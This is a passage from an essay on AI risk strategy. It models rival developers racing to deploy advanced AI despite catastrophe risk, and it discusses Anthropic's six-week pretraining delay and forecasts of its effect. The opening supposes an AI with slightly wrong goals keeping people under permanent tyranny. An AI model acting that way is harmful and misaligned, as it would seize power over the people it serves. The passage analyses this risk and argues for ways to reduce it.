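The model also assumes that failure means death, but an AI that served a small group or had slightly wrong goals might instead keep people alive under a permanent tyranny. If failure led to 1,400 years that were as bad as the years after a success would be good, the highest acceptable risk in the simplest model would fall from 97% to about 49%.

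### Why rivals might not wait

Even if everyone agreed on the best delay, competitors might not keep to it. Tan, in the May 2026 draft of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two rivals who can each deploy an advanced AI at any time. More safety research makes success likelier, but the first to deploy may win nearly everything. Let *V* be the value of the prize, *π* the chance that the AI is safe, *D* each player's loss if it isn't, and *I* the cost of deploying. If the winner takes the whole prize, the payoffs are

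$$\text{first to deploy: } \pi V - (1-\pi)D - I, \qquad \text{other player: } -(1-\pi)D.$$

The expected loss from a catastrophe is the same for both players, so it cancels out when a player compares going first with going second. Each prefers to go first whenever *πV* is greater than *I*, however large *D* is.

For example, suppose *π* is 80%, *V* is 10, *D* is 100 and *I* is 1. The first player expects to lose 13 and the other expects to lose 20, so both would rather go first even though they expect a loss from deploying. Tan calls the range of prizes where this happens the "suicide region", which here runs from 1.25 to 26.25. Raising *D* to 1,000 moves the upper limit to about 251, so a greater danger widens the range of prizes for which rivals race towards a loss.

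Players who think they are more careful than their rivals have a further reason to race. If a player believes its own AI would be safe 85% of the time and the rival's only 80%, going first adds a benefit of 5, or 5% of *D*. The more the player fears a catastrophe, the larger this benefit is.

However, the catastrophe cancels out only because each player assumes the other will deploy. Suppose instead that if one player waits, the rival deploys with probability *s*, and otherwise both get zero. Waiting then has an expected loss of 20*s*, which is better than losing 13 if *s* is below 65%. If *D* is 1,000, waiting is better when *s* is below 96.5%. A greater danger therefore does discourage racing, as long as each side thinks the other might wait. Tan contrasts this model with one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the players decide whether to cooperate before the race begins. Cooperation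 can then be stable if the loss from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of going first.

Tan suggests two remedies. One is to share the prize. In the example, this would eliminate the suicide region if the second player got about 49% of it. The other is to make whoever deploys an unsafe AI liable for the damage. Tan admits that nobody could enforce liability after extinction, but argues that it would still deter recklessness, because the same mistakes could lead to smaller disasters that courts could punish. A company that expected to go bankrupt in either case would have less to fear.

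### A six-week delay

In November 2026, the AI company Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that no incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect it better against theft. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

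The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, modelled how much this would slow AI down. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives a median delay of only two to three days in reaching dangerous capabilities, although the group thinks this is slightly too low. The delay is short because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime.

A shorter delay can do more if it is well timed and repeated. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on making AI more capable. Lifland estimates that keeping this up as AI takes over AI research would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei proposes a legal requirement of 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock,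 2026) uses the same group's model and finds that a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by about four months. During each wait, researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, which would probably require an agreement with China. Amodei rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He estimates that US models lead Chinese ones by no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases. That is enough for the eight-month wait at an initial risk of 20% in the table of Bostrom's delays, but far short of the nine years at 50%.

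How much a company gives up by delaying is a separate question from how much the delay achieves. By pausing pretraining, Anthropic may have given up six weeks in a close race to postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days. It could also have given up less than it seems. A reader of StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether the company had just reached a natural break between training runs.

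The benefit also depends on what people do with the time. Suppose the chance of disaster is 20% and falls by 10% a year through ordinary safety research. Postponing dangerous capabilities by two and a half days lowers that chance by about 0.014 percentage points. But if Anthropic's staff used the six weeks to fix a weakness that accounted for a twentieth of the danger, they would lower it by one percentage point, even if dangerous capabilities arrived on the same day.
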